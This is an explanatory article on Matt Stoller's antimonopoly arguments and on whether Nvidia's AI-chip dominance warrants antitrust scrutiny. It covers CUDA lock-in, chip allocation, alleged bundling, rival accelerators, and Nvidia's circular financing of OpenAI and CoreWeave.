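# Matt Stoller on Nvidia's dominance in AI chips and the case for antitrust scrutiny

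## Who is Matt Stoller, and why does he see AI as a monopoly problem?

Matt Stoller is an American political writer who publishes BIG, a newsletter on the politics of monopoly and finance. He is also research director of the American Economic Liberties Project, a think tank that campaigns against concentrated corporate power. He belongs to an antimonopoly movement that has pressed US authorities for about a decade to act against the largest technology companies. Parts of that movement now argue that the position of Nvidia, the largest seller of the chips used to train and run AI models, justifies scrutiny under antitrust laws, which restrict monopolies and the conduct that produces them.

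Stoller came to the subject through politics, with a degree in history and no training as an economist or lawyer. From 2008 he worked for Congressman Alan Grayson on foreclosures and Federal Reserve transparency, and from 2015 for the Senate Budget Committee. In 2016 he joined Open Markets, a research group inside the think tank New America, where he studied the Democratic Party's relationship with financial power in the twentieth century. In 2017 Open Markets praised a European fine against Google, a New America donor. New America asked the group to leave soon afterwards, though New America's leadership denied that Google had any part in the decision. In 2020 Stoller and several colleagues set up the Economic Liberties Project, which takes no corporate money.

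His book *Goliath* (2019) gives the history behind his politics. It starts with the rise of antimonopoly policy in the early twentieth century and the 1916 appointment of Louis Brandeis, a lawyer who had fought the railroad and banking trusts, to the Supreme Court. It then covers New Deal regulation and antitrust enforcement, and later the Chicago School economists, whose ideas led courts and governments to give up much of that system. Stoller sees today's monopolies as largely the result of these political choices, and he thinks other choices could undo them. His allies include the Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren and the Republican senator Josh Hawley.

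### What antitrust is for

People often call Stoller's school New Brandeisian. Brandeis thought that no single company should hold too much power over the economy, because monopolies hurt workers, weaken other businesses and slow invention. His modern followers add the political argument that a company that can decide who gets credit, who reaches customers or which technology receives money is governing people who never elected it. Zephyr Teachout (2026), a law professor in the movement, argues in *We Were Founded on Anti-Monopoly Principles* that Americans must apply the premises of their democracy to the economy if they are to be free in the rest of their lives.

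The rival view, the consumer welfare standard, has guided US courts since the late 1970s. Judges ask whether a company's conduct leaves consumers worse off, usually through higher prices, lower output or poorer quality. A merger that makes a company much larger and its products cheaper will normally pass. Its defenders value the standard because economists can measure prices and output, whereas a test of "too much power" leaves judges with little to measure and companies with little warning of what the law forbids.

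Antimonopolists reply that the standard did not win on its intellectual merits alone. In *The long game* (2025), on the blog Pluralistic, the writer Cory Doctorow describes how wealthy backers paid for judges to attend the Manne Seminars, courses at luxury resorts that taught the theory of efficient monopolies. About 40% of federal judges attended, and Doctorow cites research that found they ruled differently afterwards. This is a fair reason to ask how the doctrine spread, but it has no bearing on whether the doctrine is right.

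Both schools object if Nvidia overcharges for chips, but they may disagree if it charges a fair price and can still decide which AI companies receive scarce chips first. An antimonopolist sees the harm at once, while a strict follower of the consumer welfare standard may see none until prices or quality suffer.

The antimonopoly school's remedies also go beyond lawsuits and break-ups. The law professors Narechania and Sitaraman (2023), who thank Stoller for his suggestions, propose four for AI: rules like those for networks and utilities, industrial policy, public alternatives to private services, and cooperative governance. They also suggest that some familiar worries about AI, including bias and privacy, may partly result from market structure, since a developer facing little competition has less reason to address them.

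### What a court would require

Under US law, *monopoly power* is the ability to set prices or exclude competitors. Size alone doesn't give a company this power, and a company may hold it legally. Microsoft had it in the 1990s, when nearly every personal computer ran Windows and software makers had to go through Windows to reach customers.

*Monopolization* is the offence, under section 2 of the Sherman Act of 1890, of gaining or keeping monopoly power through exclusionary conduct. The law review article *Monopolization in Generative AI Market* describes such conduct as acts reasonably capable of creating, enlarging or prolonging monopoly power. For example, the advocacy group Public Knowledge recounts that Microsoft recognized that the web browser would become the next gateway to computing, and used several strategies to shut the browser maker Netscape out of the market. The landmark antitrust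 case against Microsoft followed.

In 2024, after reports of US investigations into Nvidia had begun to appear, Diana Moss of the Progressive Policy Institute told GZERO Media for *All antitrust eyes are on Nvidia* that what matters is how a company succeeds. A company that wins by being cheaper or more innovative has less to fear from antitrust law than one that wins by squeezing out rivals and raising prices. A federal judge had just found Google liable for abusing its monopoly in online search, which showed that technology companies can be held liable for such conduct.

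*Tying* means selling one product only on condition that the buyer also takes another. A plaintiff normally has to show that the seller has market power over the product the buyer actually wants. Some AI investments come close to tying. According to ProMarket, a publication on competition policy based at the University of Chicago, Microsoft and Amazon invested in language model developers and obtained commitments from them to spend money on the investors' cloud services. Cloud companies without billions to invest then struggled to compete for the developers' business, and OpenAI at one point threatened antitrust action over the spending terms it faced. These deals are hard to classify legally as tying because they combine finance with exclusivity and need no explicit tying agreement.

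### What Nvidia sells, and how much of it

Nvidia began by designing chips for video games. A graphics processing unit, or GPU, does many simple calculations at once, which is what a computer needs to draw a moving scene. Training a neural network also requires many simple calculations at once, mostly to multiply large grids of numbers. GPUs therefore became the leading *AI accelerators*, the chips built for the large parallel calculations behind AI models. Developers program Nvidia's GPUs through CUDA, the company's proprietary software platform.

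Nvidia has since expanded well beyond the chip. Megan Kirkwood, a fellow at Tech Policy Press, traced this expansion in a series of three articles that ended with *Nvidia is Building a Shield of Concentrated Power* (2025). The first article covers the company's growth from gaming supplier to industry giant, and the second covers its spread up and down the layers of technology AI depends on. Nvidia's newest product, the Vera Rubin NVL72, is a whole rack of equipment that links 72 GPUs so they can work on one problem.

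Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, double the figure from a year earlier. Data centres accounted for $107.6 billion of it. Net income was $65.3 billion, or about 56 cents per dollar of revenue, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). Gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of the goods, was 74.8%. Nvidia expects revenue of about $130 billion in the following quarter, assuming no sales of data centre computing products to China.

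Margins like these could come from monopoly power or from having the best product during a shortage, and financial accounts alone cannot show which. A court would want evidence of whether rivals could have won customers and what Nvidia did to stop them.

The customer breakdown is more useful for understanding Stoller's argument. *Hyperscalers*, the largest cloud companies, accounted for $60.1 billion of the data centre revenue, according to secwatch.observer's summary of the company's filing, *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). The other $47.5 billion came from a group that includes specialized AI clouds, industrial companies and other businesses, and sales to that group had nearly tripled in a year. The growth rates imply that the hyperscalers' share of Nvidia's data centre sales fell from a little over two-thirds to 56% over that year.

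### The October 2025 essay

Stoller (2025) set out his view of the AI boom in *Monopoly Round-Up*, an instalment of his weekly news digest subtitled "Will the Trade War Pop the AI Bubble?". He begins with China, which dominates the supply of rare earths, a group of materials used in advanced electronics. China had just announced worldwide export controls on them and said it would pay particular attention to those used in high-end semiconductors. Stoller argues that the Chinese government could now decide who takes part in the modern economy, and whether Americans could keep building AI data centres. The monopolist here is a state, but its control over something everyone else needs is the same kind of power that worries Stoller in companies.

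He writes that people in financial markets talk every day about a generative AI bubble that is holding up the US economy. If the country's growth depends on one kind of construction, anyone who can interrupt it can badly hurt the country.

Stoller writes that AI is "a genuine technological innovation", and he does not want to belittle what machine learning can do. He complains that people confuse engineering progress with the pattern of financial investment. A technology can work very well even if investors put too much money into it or put it in the wrong places. Railways worked, for example, but many of the people who financed them in the nineteenth century lost everything.

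Stoller connects his account of a bubble to monopoly by arguing that the investment decisions come from a few firms that control profits across the economy. A small number of people at those firms have bet on an enormous build-out of data centres, and because their firms hold so much of the country's profit, they have made that bet for the whole country. In a less concentrated economy, thousands of companies would have held the same money, and some would have bet on AI and others on something else.

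His example is Meta. Mark Zuckerberg renamed Facebook a few years earlier because he believed virtual and augmented reality would be the next computing platform. Stoller says the company then spent $45 billion on "the Metaverse", its name for a set of virtual worlds, and lost most of the money. The social networks still earned all of the profit. Zuckerberg's fortune nonetheless doubled to more than $200 billion, and investors, Stoller says, "had no problem with this". An ordinary company that misjudged the future so badly would have run short of money or changed its management. Meta could carry on, and it is now one of the firms paying for the AI build-out.

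The example shows that a very profitable company can afford an expensive mistake, but it is weaker evidence about monopoly. Zuckerberg controls a majority of Meta's votes through a special class of shares, so shareholders could not have removed him even if Meta had faced fierce competition. Spending on virtual reality was one of investors' main complaints in 2022, when Meta's shares lost more than half their value, and the shares recovered after the company cut costs. Part of what Stoller attributes to concentrated markets may therefore be due to Meta's voting structure.

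Nvidia's accounts partly support his broader claim about who directs the money. A handful of hyperscalers still buy more than half of what Nvidia sells to data centres, but their share has been falling, which suggests that their control over the build-out is not tightening. The figures may overstate the newcomers' strength, because Nvidia has invested in some of them, which critics call *circular financing*. A year later, the bubble had not burst and Nvidia's data centre sales had more than doubled, although sales also rise during a bubble.

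The essay makes its argument about investment without singling out Nvidia, which is typical of Stoller's work. His main targets in technology have been Google, Apple, Meta and Amazon. In *Congress Gets Ready to Smash Big Tech Monopolies*, he welcomed the congressional investigation of those four companies as historic, and he discussed three of them when he explained monopoly to the technology critic Ed Zitron in the podcast episode *Matt Stoller Explains Monopolies* (2024). His general theory and his view of the AI boom apply readily to Nvidia, but others have made most of the detailed case against the company.

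David Dayen, executive editor of *The American Prospect*, co-hosts the podcast *Organized Money* with Stoller. In *The Bank of Nvidia*, Dayen (2026) accuses the company of using its new power "to monopolize and control" what people consider the century's most important industry, and of endangering that industry's finances in the process. Dayen's charge is much more specific than anything in Stoller's argument about investment.

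### Do barriers matter more than size?

Many economists and policy writers share Stoller's dislike of monopoly but think he looks for it in the wrong place. In *How to fight monopoly*, Yglesias (2026) uses the film industry as an example. The studio Skydance has bought both Paramount and Warner Bros., leaving Hollywood more concentrated than ever, yet 2026 is on course to be its best year at the box office since the pandemic. Small studios such as A24 have had some of the most profitable hits, and the big studios could not prevent this because almost anyone is free to make a film. Yglesias concludes that the way to fight monopoly, in most cases, is to remove barriers to entry. These include state laws that require permission to open a medical facility, the legal cap on training places for doctors, and the rules that stop carmakers from selling directly to drivers.

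If he is right, the question is what prevents another company from designing and selling a good accelerator, not how much revenue Nvidia earns. *Monopolization in Generative AI Market* contains a similar but more hopeful argument about AI models, that if computing power keeps getting cheaper, more firms will be able to afford a model good enough to compete. But a model can be good enough to compete without matching those at the frontier, and the companies at the frontier have responded to cheaper computing by buying much more of it.

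Antimonopoly advocates reply that dominant companies build many of the barriers themselves. Lina Khan chaired the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal antitrust agencies, from 2021 to 2025. In *Stop Worshiping the American Tech Giants*, Khan (2025) argues that Google, Apple and Amazon kept their dominance mainly by buying rivals and building anticompetitive barriers around their businesses. Yglesias partly agrees, writing that established companies would block competition if they could and that they succeed in plenty of industries. Most of his examples, however, are barriers that governments created and could repeal, which legislatures cannot do with barriers made of contracts, acquisitions and software.

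The courts have not always accepted Khan's account. Facebook's purchase of Instagram is the movement's standard example of a company buying off a threat, but in November 2025 a federal judge ruled against the FTC's attempt to undo it. The judge found that Meta no longer held a monopoly, in large part because TikTok had become a serious competitor. TikTok's rise is the kind of entry Yglesias has in mind, and it happened while Meta's supposed moat was in place.

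In December 2021, the FTC sued to block Nvidia's $40 billion purchase of Arm, a British firm whose chip designs much of the industry licenses, before the deal went through. It objected that the deal would give one of the largest chip companies control over technology that its rivals needed for their own products, and a reason to hold them back. Nvidia abandoned the purchase about two months later. The FTC said this was the first time in many years that companies had dropped a vertical merger, one between a supplier and its customer or potential customer, during litigation. Khan's side can fairly cite Arm as a barrier that enforcement prevented. CUDA is a harder case for them because Nvidia developed it in-house, so there was no merger to block.

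## How do CUDA and scarce supply keep customers with Nvidia?

Nvidia launched CUDA about twenty years ago and gave it away. In an interview with Schneider and Hauser (2023), *Why Nvidia Keeps Winning*, the chip analyst Doug O'Laughlin says that from perhaps 2010 Nvidia gave researchers free software and GPUs, so they learned to solve their problems on its chips and tuned their code to match. CUDA works only with Nvidia's chips. By the time large language models created a rush for computing power, much of the world's AI software already depended on CUDA. Economists call this *lock-in*, meaning that a customer stays with one supplier because switching would cost too much.

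### From PyTorch to the chip

An engineer training a language model today will probably write it in PyTorch, a free framework that works with chips from several makers. One line of PyTorch can multiply two large grids of numbers, and the engineer doesn't have to specify how the chip should do it.

On an Nvidia machine, PyTorch passes the multiplication to cuBLAS, Nvidia's library for linear algebra, and many other standard steps to cuDNN, a second Nvidia library. These libraries contain *kernels*, small programs that run on the GPU. A multiplication kernel cuts the grids into tiles, assigns each tile to a group of processing threads, and keeps the numbers those threads need in the fastest memory on the chip. Nvidia's software translates kernels into PTX, an intermediate code for all its GPUs, and then into SASS, the machine instructions for a particular GPU model. *The CUDA Gamble and the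 Gamers' "R&D Tax"*, an online book chapter, follows a calculation down through these layers and describes the engineer at the top as never thinking about any of them.

Some of the layers are much harder to move than others:

| Layer | With Nvidia | Work needed for a rival's chip |
|---|---|---|
| Model code | PyTorch | Little for AMD; more for Google's or Amazon's chips |
| Standard kernels | cuBLAS, cuDNN | The rival supplies its own; the buyer tests speed and accuracy |
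| Custom kernels | CUDA code, sometimes PTX | Translate or rewrite, then retune |
| Traffic between chips | NCCL library, NVLink connections | Swap the library and retest at full scale |
| Machine code | SASS | The rival's compiler produces it |

Most of the cost is in the third and fourth rows. AI companies get more work out of expensive chips by writing custom kernels that exploit details of the hardware. Nvidia's GPUs run threads in groups of 32, for example, while AMD's data centre GPUs use groups of 64. AMD offers a tool that translates most CUDA code automatically, but a translated kernel can give the right answer and still run slowly. Google's chips have a different design, so developers have to rewrite CUDA kernels from scratch.

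Nvidia once had to persuade customers to rewrite software for its chips. Jensen Huang, its chief executive, recalls in Stratechery's *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Accelerated Computing* (2026) that algorithms written for ordinary processors ran badly on GPUs, so Nvidia had to rewrite them. He says the new versions ran 10, 50 or 100 times faster, which made the effort "totally worth it". A company that moves from Nvidia to another accelerator might save a quarter or a third of its chip bill, which is a lot of money but a far weaker reason to rewrite working software than a speedup of that size.

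O'Laughlin says a challenger has to match Nvidia's software, chips and networking at once, because a large model runs across thousands of chips that must constantly exchange results. Several startups built good chips but had too little software to go with them. Others designed theirs for the image-recognition networks popular at the time and were unprepared when the field moved to transformers, the design behind today's language models. Nvidia's more flexible GPUs could run both kinds of network.

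### What a switch costs

Suppose that switching to a rival's chips costs a buyer $25 million in engineering and delay, however many chips it buys, and that the rival's chips are just as good. A startup spending $100 million on chips needs a 25% discount to break even, while a cloud company spending $1 billion needs only 2.5%. If each of the rival's chips does 10% less work, both buyers need more chips, and the break-even discounts rise to 32.5% and about 12%.

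The smaller buyer in this example is realistic. One company told the French competition authority in 2024 that training a leading model took 1,000 to 2,000 GPUs for a few weeks, and another put the price of Nvidia's best GPU at €30,000 to €40,000. At that price, the GPUs would have cost €30 million to €80 million.

The example probably exaggerates the gap, because a large cloud company has more software to move. If moving it cost $100 million, the company would need a 10% discount. A startup can also spread the cost over several years of purchases, if it is confident of surviving that long. Even so, hyperscalers can leave more easily than startups, and Nvidia knows it. Jack FitzGerald of the Open Markets Institute, the antimonopoly group Stoller once worked for, writes in *Google's Proprietary AI Chips and a Playbook for Stopping Private Equity* (2026) that Nvidia's Blackwell chip costs an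 estimated $6,400 to produce and sells for up to $40,000. At 25% off that top price, the chip would still sell for more than four times its production cost, though that cost leaves out research. Nvidia could therefore cut prices for the customers most able to leave and charge everyone else full price.

AI may be making the switch cheaper. Huang told Stratechery that all of Nvidia's software engineers now use coding agents, and that many have not written a line of code in a while. Agents are well suited to rewriting kernels because they can run the new version, compare its output with the old one's and time it. If the fixed cost in the example fell from $25 million to $5 million, the startup would need a discount of only 5%.

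Even with cheaper code, a very large purchase could still go wrong. Huang puts the cost of a one-gigawatt data centre at $50 billion to $60 billion, of which only $15 billion to $17 billion goes on land, power and the building. Most of the rest is computing equipment, and a buyer who has never run a rival's chips at that scale may pay extra for a system that has already worked for others.

### Who gets the chips?

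These calculations assume that buyers can get as many Nvidia chips as they want, but since 2023 they often haven't been able to. When Stratechery asked Huang in March 2026 what was limiting the industry, he said supplies of almost everything were tight and "you couldn't double anything, really".

When demand exceeds supply, chipmakers often agree volumes and delivery dates with buyers in advance and divide up what they can make, though they could instead raise prices until enough buyers give up. The technology analyst Scott Bickley told Daniel (2024), in *Here's why Nvidia's aggressive sales tactics are in the DOJ's crosshairs*, that the semiconductor industry has always worked this way, under contracts both sides accept. But this practice, called *allocation*, lets the seller choose who gets chips and when, and an AI developer whose chips arrive six months late may release a model that competitors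 have already overtaken.

Nvidia's rivals face shortages too, because they draw on many of the same suppliers. Bloomberg's *How the AI Boom Created the Most Valuable Monopolies in History* names the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC and the memory maker SK Hynix among the companies Nvidia relies on. In *AI: The World Without the Kingmaker* (2026), the commentator Michael Parekh credits Huang with having "locked up the world's memory and chip supply" through personal dealings with other chief executives. When Stratechery asked Huang whether Nvidia was the biggest winner from scarcity, he answered that it was the largest company in the field and had planned well. Ordering early is good management, but it can leave less supply for a challenger that has a good design but no factory of its own.

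Nvidia has acknowledged giving priority to customers it thinks will use the chips soonest, according to a Bloomberg report that Kirkwood quotes. It has a sound reason, since chips can't be used in an unfinished data centre, and Huang says he wishes more than anything that buildings and power would arrive faster. But Nvidia decides who is ready, and a customer that has designed its data centre around Nvidia's complete systems will often be ready first. Allocating chips by readiness could therefore look much like allocating them by loyalty.

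Nvidia's allocation of scarce chips could discourage customers from switching even if Nvidia never threatened anyone. Suppose a startup could move $20 million of a $100 million order to a rival at 30% off, saving $6 million. If it feared that moving the business would add a 10% chance of a delay costing $80 million, the expected loss of $8 million would exceed the savings, and it would keep the whole order with Nvidia.

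### The alleged penalties and bundles

Stoller does not appear to have said anything specific about CUDA or chip allocation. The public allegations come mostly from rivals, analysts, advocacy groups and unnamed people familiar with the US investigation.

In September 2024, Bloomberg's unnamed sources said Justice Department officials were worried that Nvidia made it hard to change suppliers and that it penalized buyers who did not use its chips exclusively. Regulators also asked whether customers who used only Nvidia's chips, or who bought its complete systems, received better prices and supply. These questions are evidence only of what regulators suspected, and none of these reports included a contract or named a customer who had been punished.

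The analyst Patrick Moorhead told Daniel that all of Nvidia's competitors had complained to him about its tactics. Nvidia's customers had not complained, though they said they wanted a more "balanced supply chain". Both accounts are weak evidence about Nvidia's tactics, because competitors have good reason to complain and customers who depend on Nvidia for their next delivery have good reason to keep quiet.

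Moorhead thought investigators might be looking for exclusionary rebates, which are discounts that depend on not buying from a competitor. These can do more harm than their size suggests. Suppose a company needs 100 chips at $1,000 each, and 80 of them can only come from Nvidia. Nvidia offers 10% off everything if the company buys all 100 from it, for a total of $90,000. If the company buys 20 elsewhere, it pays Nvidia $80,000 for the other 80, so the 20 must cost less than $10,000 for it to save money. The rival must charge less than $500 a chip to beat a 10% discount. There is no public proof that Nvidia has offered such terms, and these cases are hard to win even with documents. The European Commission fined Intel €1.06 billion over its rebates in 2009, but the EU's highest court ruled against the Commission in 2024 after a lower court had found errors in its economic analysis.

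Jim Keller, who runs the rival chipmaker Tenstorrent, said in August 2024 that customers often felt pressured to buy Nvidia's networking equipment to be sure of getting its AI chips, but he did not think Nvidia's sales tactics were illegal. Daniel Hanley of the Open Markets Institute was more critical, telling Bloomberg that bundling creates a "walled garden" that steers buyers to Nvidia's hardware and squeezes out competition.

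Bickley had heard a milder account, that Nvidia strongly encourages customers to buy its other equipment but lets the largest use their own hardware and data centre designs. Both accounts could be true, because a hyperscaler can refuse the networking equipment knowing that Nvidia needs its business, while a startup may not dare. Bickley's evidence about the largest buyers is therefore a poor guide to how Nvidia treats the customers most likely to feel pressure. There are also good technical reasons to sell chips and networking together, as O'Laughlin's account of large models suggests, so a tying case would depend on whether customers could really buy one without the other.

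Nvidia responds to the allegations by saying that it "wins on merit" and that customers can choose whatever suits them best. Huang similarly told Stratechery that Nvidia designs complete systems but lets customers take any piece, and that "they don't have to use all Nvidia chips". The best test would be whether customers who bought only from Nvidia got their chips sooner or at lower prices than equally ready customers who also bought from its rivals. Nvidia has the delivery and price records, and investigators can demand them.

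### What the French authority concluded

France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, concluded in *Opinion 24-A-05*, its study of the generative AI industry published on 28 June 2024, that Nvidia "appears to have a dominant position" in the components needed to train foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which many AI products are built. Dominance is roughly the European equivalent of monopoly power.

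The opinion also mentions price fixing, supply restrictions, unfair contract terms and discrimination, but its source for these potential risks is a study by France Digitale, an association of startups and investors that had interviewed about 40 companies. The opinion says that its purpose was to understand the industry and that it did not rule on whether anyone had broken the law. Some accounts still treat the risks as findings against Nvidia, and the authority's own press release, *Generative artificial intelligence* (2024), adds to the confusion by saying that the authority "found" them.

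The authority reported concern about the industry's dependence on CUDA, the only software fully compatible with the GPUs it needs. One respondent said AMD's alternative, ROCm, appeared to be used very little. France Digitale complained about *neoclouds*, newer companies such as CoreWeave that mainly rent out AI accelerators. It said those with a preferred partnership with Nvidia could offer GPUs at rates "80% more cost-effective" than general cloud companies. If that figure is right, Nvidia's choice of partners could decide which cloud companies survive, but the opinion does not explain how France Digitale arrived at the figure.

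### Rival chips in 2026

Google is the clearest evidence that a leading AI company can do without Nvidia. It first deployed its own accelerator, the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), in 2015 and now trains its Gemini models on TPUs. Amazon has built an $11 billion data centre in Indiana around its Trainium chips. FitzGerald calls it the world's largest cluster without Nvidia chips. The AI developer Anthropic has committed to using Trainium, and Microsoft plans to rely largely on its own chip, Maia. All three cloud companies are the kind of buyer that needed only a 2.5% discount.

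AMD sells its accelerators to anyone, and in October 2025 it announced that OpenAI would deploy 6 gigawatts of them. To win the order, AMD gave OpenAI the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares for a cent each if the project met certain targets. This arrangement works much like a very large discount and suggests how much a challenger may have to give up, even to a customer of OpenAI's size.

AMD has still lost ground. Over six quarters, Nvidia's data centre revenue rose from $30.8 billion to $62.3 billion and AMD's from $3.5 billion to $5.4 billion, according to ARPU's *The Wrong Nvidia Moat*. For each dollar Nvidia took in, AMD went from taking in about 11 cents to about 9, and AMD's figure includes ordinary server processors. *Chipping away at the myth of the indispensable company*, a commentary by Henriques and Jeffrey Sonnenfeld (2026), is more hopeful, arguing that Nvidia's lead "is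 narrowing fast" as American rivals gather strength. Both could be right, because comparing Nvidia's sales with AMD's leaves out the chips Google and Amazon build for their own data centres.

Portable software should help the challengers. OpenAI developed Triton, a free language for writing kernels. Engineers can write a kernel more quickly in Triton than in CUDA and compile it for both Nvidia's and AMD's chips. The UXL Foundation, whose members include Google and Intel, set out to create open software for several types of accelerator. With these projects, buyers have less code to rewrite, but engineers may still have to retune it for each chip to get the best speed.

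FitzGerald doubts that any of this will free AI startups. Google, Amazon and Microsoft hold about two-thirds of the cloud market and offer their chips mainly through their own clouds. A startup that tunes its software for TPUs becomes dependent on Google, which also competes with it in AI models. FitzGerald also cites the UK competition authority's finding that fewer than 1% of cloud customers switch providers each year. He suggests that Europe may need to extend its rules on switching between clouds to cover the chips.

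Stoller overstates the point when he writes that customers can rent TPUs but not buy them. Two months earlier, Broadcom, which helps Google make TPUs, had disclosed that Anthropic had ordered $21 billion worth of TPU systems. Competition between cloud companies can help startups pay to switch from Nvidia. In 2024 Amazon offered startups that used its chips up to $300,000 in extra cloud credits, although the French competition authority warned that such credits could tie startups to the cloud company that issued them.

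Anthropic has done more than most companies to avoid depending on one supplier, and runs its models on chips from Google, Amazon and Nvidia. This gives it bargaining power, but its engineers have to maintain and tune software for three kinds of hardware. A company spending billions on computing can easily justify that expense, while a startup spending $100 million would struggle to pay for it even once.

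## Do Nvidia's investments in its customers decide who can build frontier AI?

In February 2026 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, raised $110 billion in a funding round. Nvidia, which sells chips to OpenAI, committed $30 billion of it. In a post, Stoller called the round part of a "thicket of circular financing" with "a whiff of Ponzi". The financing is circular because OpenAI can spend Nvidia's money on Nvidia's chips. A Ponzi scheme has no real business and pays earlier investors with money from later ones. Stoller did not allege fraud, and his October 2025 essay had accepted that AI is a real innovation. Even without fraud, deals like this make it hard to tell how much of the demand for chips comes from people who want AI and how much is funded by Nvidia itself.

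Stoller and Dayen discussed the financing at more length on *The AI Bubble Everyone Wants To Pop*, an episode of their podcast Organized Money, with Advait Arun of the Center for Public Enterprise and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute. According to the episode's summary, companies with little AI revenue are promising billions for data centres through "increasingly arcane financing schemes". The summary names Google and Meta as the spenders but doesn't mention Nvidia, so the February post is the more direct attack on Nvidia.

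### From $100 billion to $30 billion

In September 2025, OpenAI and Nvidia signed a letter of intent for Nvidia to invest up to $100 billion in stages as OpenAI built data centres with 10 gigawatts of capacity, roughly the output of ten large nuclear reactors. Fortune (2025) reported that the deal was by far the largest in a series in which Nvidia had invested in its customers or lent them money, and that the announcement added to investors' unease about a bubble.

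A letter of intent usually commits neither side to the full amount, and Nvidia's planned $100 billion investment in OpenAI soon shrank. *Is the Great AI meltdown imminent?* (Marcus, 2026) reported that Nvidia was hinting early in 2026 at an investment nearer $20 billion, and argued that the retreat would be a huge problem for a company spending money as fast as OpenAI. Nvidia settled on $30 billion. Huang later said that this "might be the last" such investment and that $100 billion was "probably not in the cards". Critics who still cite the $100 billion figure therefore overstate what Nvidia invested.

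In July 2026 reporters learned that Nvidia was discussing another form of support, a guarantee of up to $250 billion so that OpenAI could lease a giant data centre in Ohio. Nvidia's shares fell 4.5% that morning, according to Axios' *Nvidia reignites "circular" financing concerns as it weighs OpenAI deal* (2026). Parekh also mentioned discussions about financing $350 billion of OpenAI's chip purchases, which would have been much more directly circular.

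The agreement Nvidia signed on 17 August was smaller and covered no chip purchases. SB Energy, a SoftBank-backed developer, will build and own the campus on the site of a former uranium enrichment plant, and OpenAI will rent it for 20 years. Nvidia supports the first 4.25 gigawatts and has an option on the remaining 3.75. It is also investing $1.5 billion in SB Energy, according to NVIDIA (2026).

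Dina (2026), in *Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI*, compares the arrangement to a car lease in which someone guarantees that the car will be worth a set amount at the end. If OpenAI defaults or becomes insolvent, SB Energy must first look for another tenant at the same rent and, if that fails, try to sell. Nvidia pays only the remaining shortfall, up to $105 billion in total. OpenAI has agreed to pay Nvidia back, but that promise would be worth little if insolvency triggered the guarantee.

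Nvidia's *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence* describes slightly broader support, including defined portions of the lease and power payments. The guarantee takes effect in phases between 2028 and 2030 as the buildings open, and Nvidia's exposure falls as OpenAI pays its rent. OpenAI expects the first 800 megawatts in 2028.

OpenAI needs the guarantee because it has no investment-grade credit rating, and landlords and lenders want to know who will pay if it can't. In *AI labs flock to the Bank of Jensen* (2026), the journalist Liz Hoffman describes Nvidia as essentially lending OpenAI its own rating.

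Nvidia now says OpenAI's existing and planned commitments total about 12 gigawatts of Nvidia equipment through 2030, more than the 10 gigawatts in the original plan, even though the promised investment fell by 70%. This makes it hard to argue that the $100 billion persuaded OpenAI to choose Nvidia, although the guarantee replaced some of the lost support.

### CoreWeave

CoreWeave began as a cryptocurrency miner and became the largest of the neoclouds. Nvidia has supported it as a supplier, shareholder, customer and guarantor. The Information reports that in about 2023, Nvidia agreed to spend $1.3 billion over several years renting back chips it had sold to CoreWeave, which gave the young company an invaluable early boost. Lenders deciding whether to finance the little-known company could see that the world's leading chip designer was already a customer.

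Nvidia put $250 million into CoreWeave's troubled stock market flotation in 2025 and held more than 6% of the company later that year. In September 2025, it promised to buy up to $6.3 billion of computing capacity if CoreWeave could not find other customers for it. According to *Nvidia looked invincible. Now it's showing cracks* (Tully, 2025), this promise helps CoreWeave accept startups such as Mistral and Cohere as customers, whose credit would otherwise be too weak. All 33 of CoreWeave's data centres held Nvidia's chips at the time.

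Nvidia has a strong commercial reason to do this. In one quarter of 2025, three customers accounted for 52% of its sales. Analysts identified them as Microsoft, Amazon and Google's parent, Alphabet, all of which were developing chips to replace Nvidia's. An industry source told Tully that Nvidia feared its products would become interchangeable with competitors' and its margins would collapse, as happens to most hardware makers. By helping CoreWeave grow, Nvidia gains a large buyer that has no chip of its own.

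CoreWeave is an awkward case for Stoller's side. It competes with the three companies that hold most of the cloud market, and it probably could not have grown so quickly without Nvidia. Antimonopolists who want more cloud companies should welcome it. But it depends on Nvidia for its chips, part of its capital and some of its credit, so it is unlikely to give AMD much business.

### One gigawatt in numbers

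Each stage of the September 2025 plan covered about one gigawatt. Tully reports that Nvidia would contribute $10 billion to a stage and OpenAI $40 billion, and that an estimated $30 billion of that $50 billion would be spent on Nvidia's chips. Nvidia expects more revenue per gigawatt in Ohio, with $150 billion to $200 billion from each generation of equipment in the first 4.25 gigawatts, or about $35 billion to $47 billion per gigawatt.

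The $10 billion works like a discount if Nvidia pays more for its OpenAI shares than other investors would. If they would have paid $10 billion for the same shares, OpenAI has sold part of itself at the market price. If they would have paid only $5 billion, Nvidia has given its customer an extra $5 billion.

| What other investors would pay for the shares | Discount on $30 billion of chips | Discount on $40 billion of chips |
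|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 0% | 0% |
| $8 billion | 7% | 5% |
| $5 billion | 17% | 13% |
| Nothing | 33% | 25% |

The first two rows are probably closest to the truth for OpenAI. Other investors supplied $80 billion of the February 2026 round, including $50 billion from Amazon, which makes rival chips. Amazon has its own business reasons to invest, so the price it paid is an imperfect guide, but OpenAI clearly had other sources of funding. A weaker startup might not, so the same kind of investment could be worth much more to it than the face value.

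A rival would struggle to match the larger discounts. At a gross margin of 75%, chips that Nvidia sells for $30 billion cost it about $7.5 billion to supply. Nvidia could cut the price by a third and have $12.5 billion left. AMD's margin in 2025 was just under 50%, so the same order would cost it about $15 billion to supply and leave it with $5 billion after the same discount. These margins are company-wide and only a rough guide to any one chip, but they show why a discount Nvidia can afford may leave a competitor with little to spend on its next design. A chip startup would not have $10 billion to invest.

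AMD competed another way, by giving OpenAI rights to up to 10% of its shares. *12 October 2025* (Evans, 2025) valued that stake at perhaps $75 billion. Spread over 6 gigawatts, that is $12.5 billion per gigawatt, more than Nvidia was offering. So a rival could match Nvidia's terms, but AMD had to offer up to a tenth of itself and received no shares in OpenAI in return.

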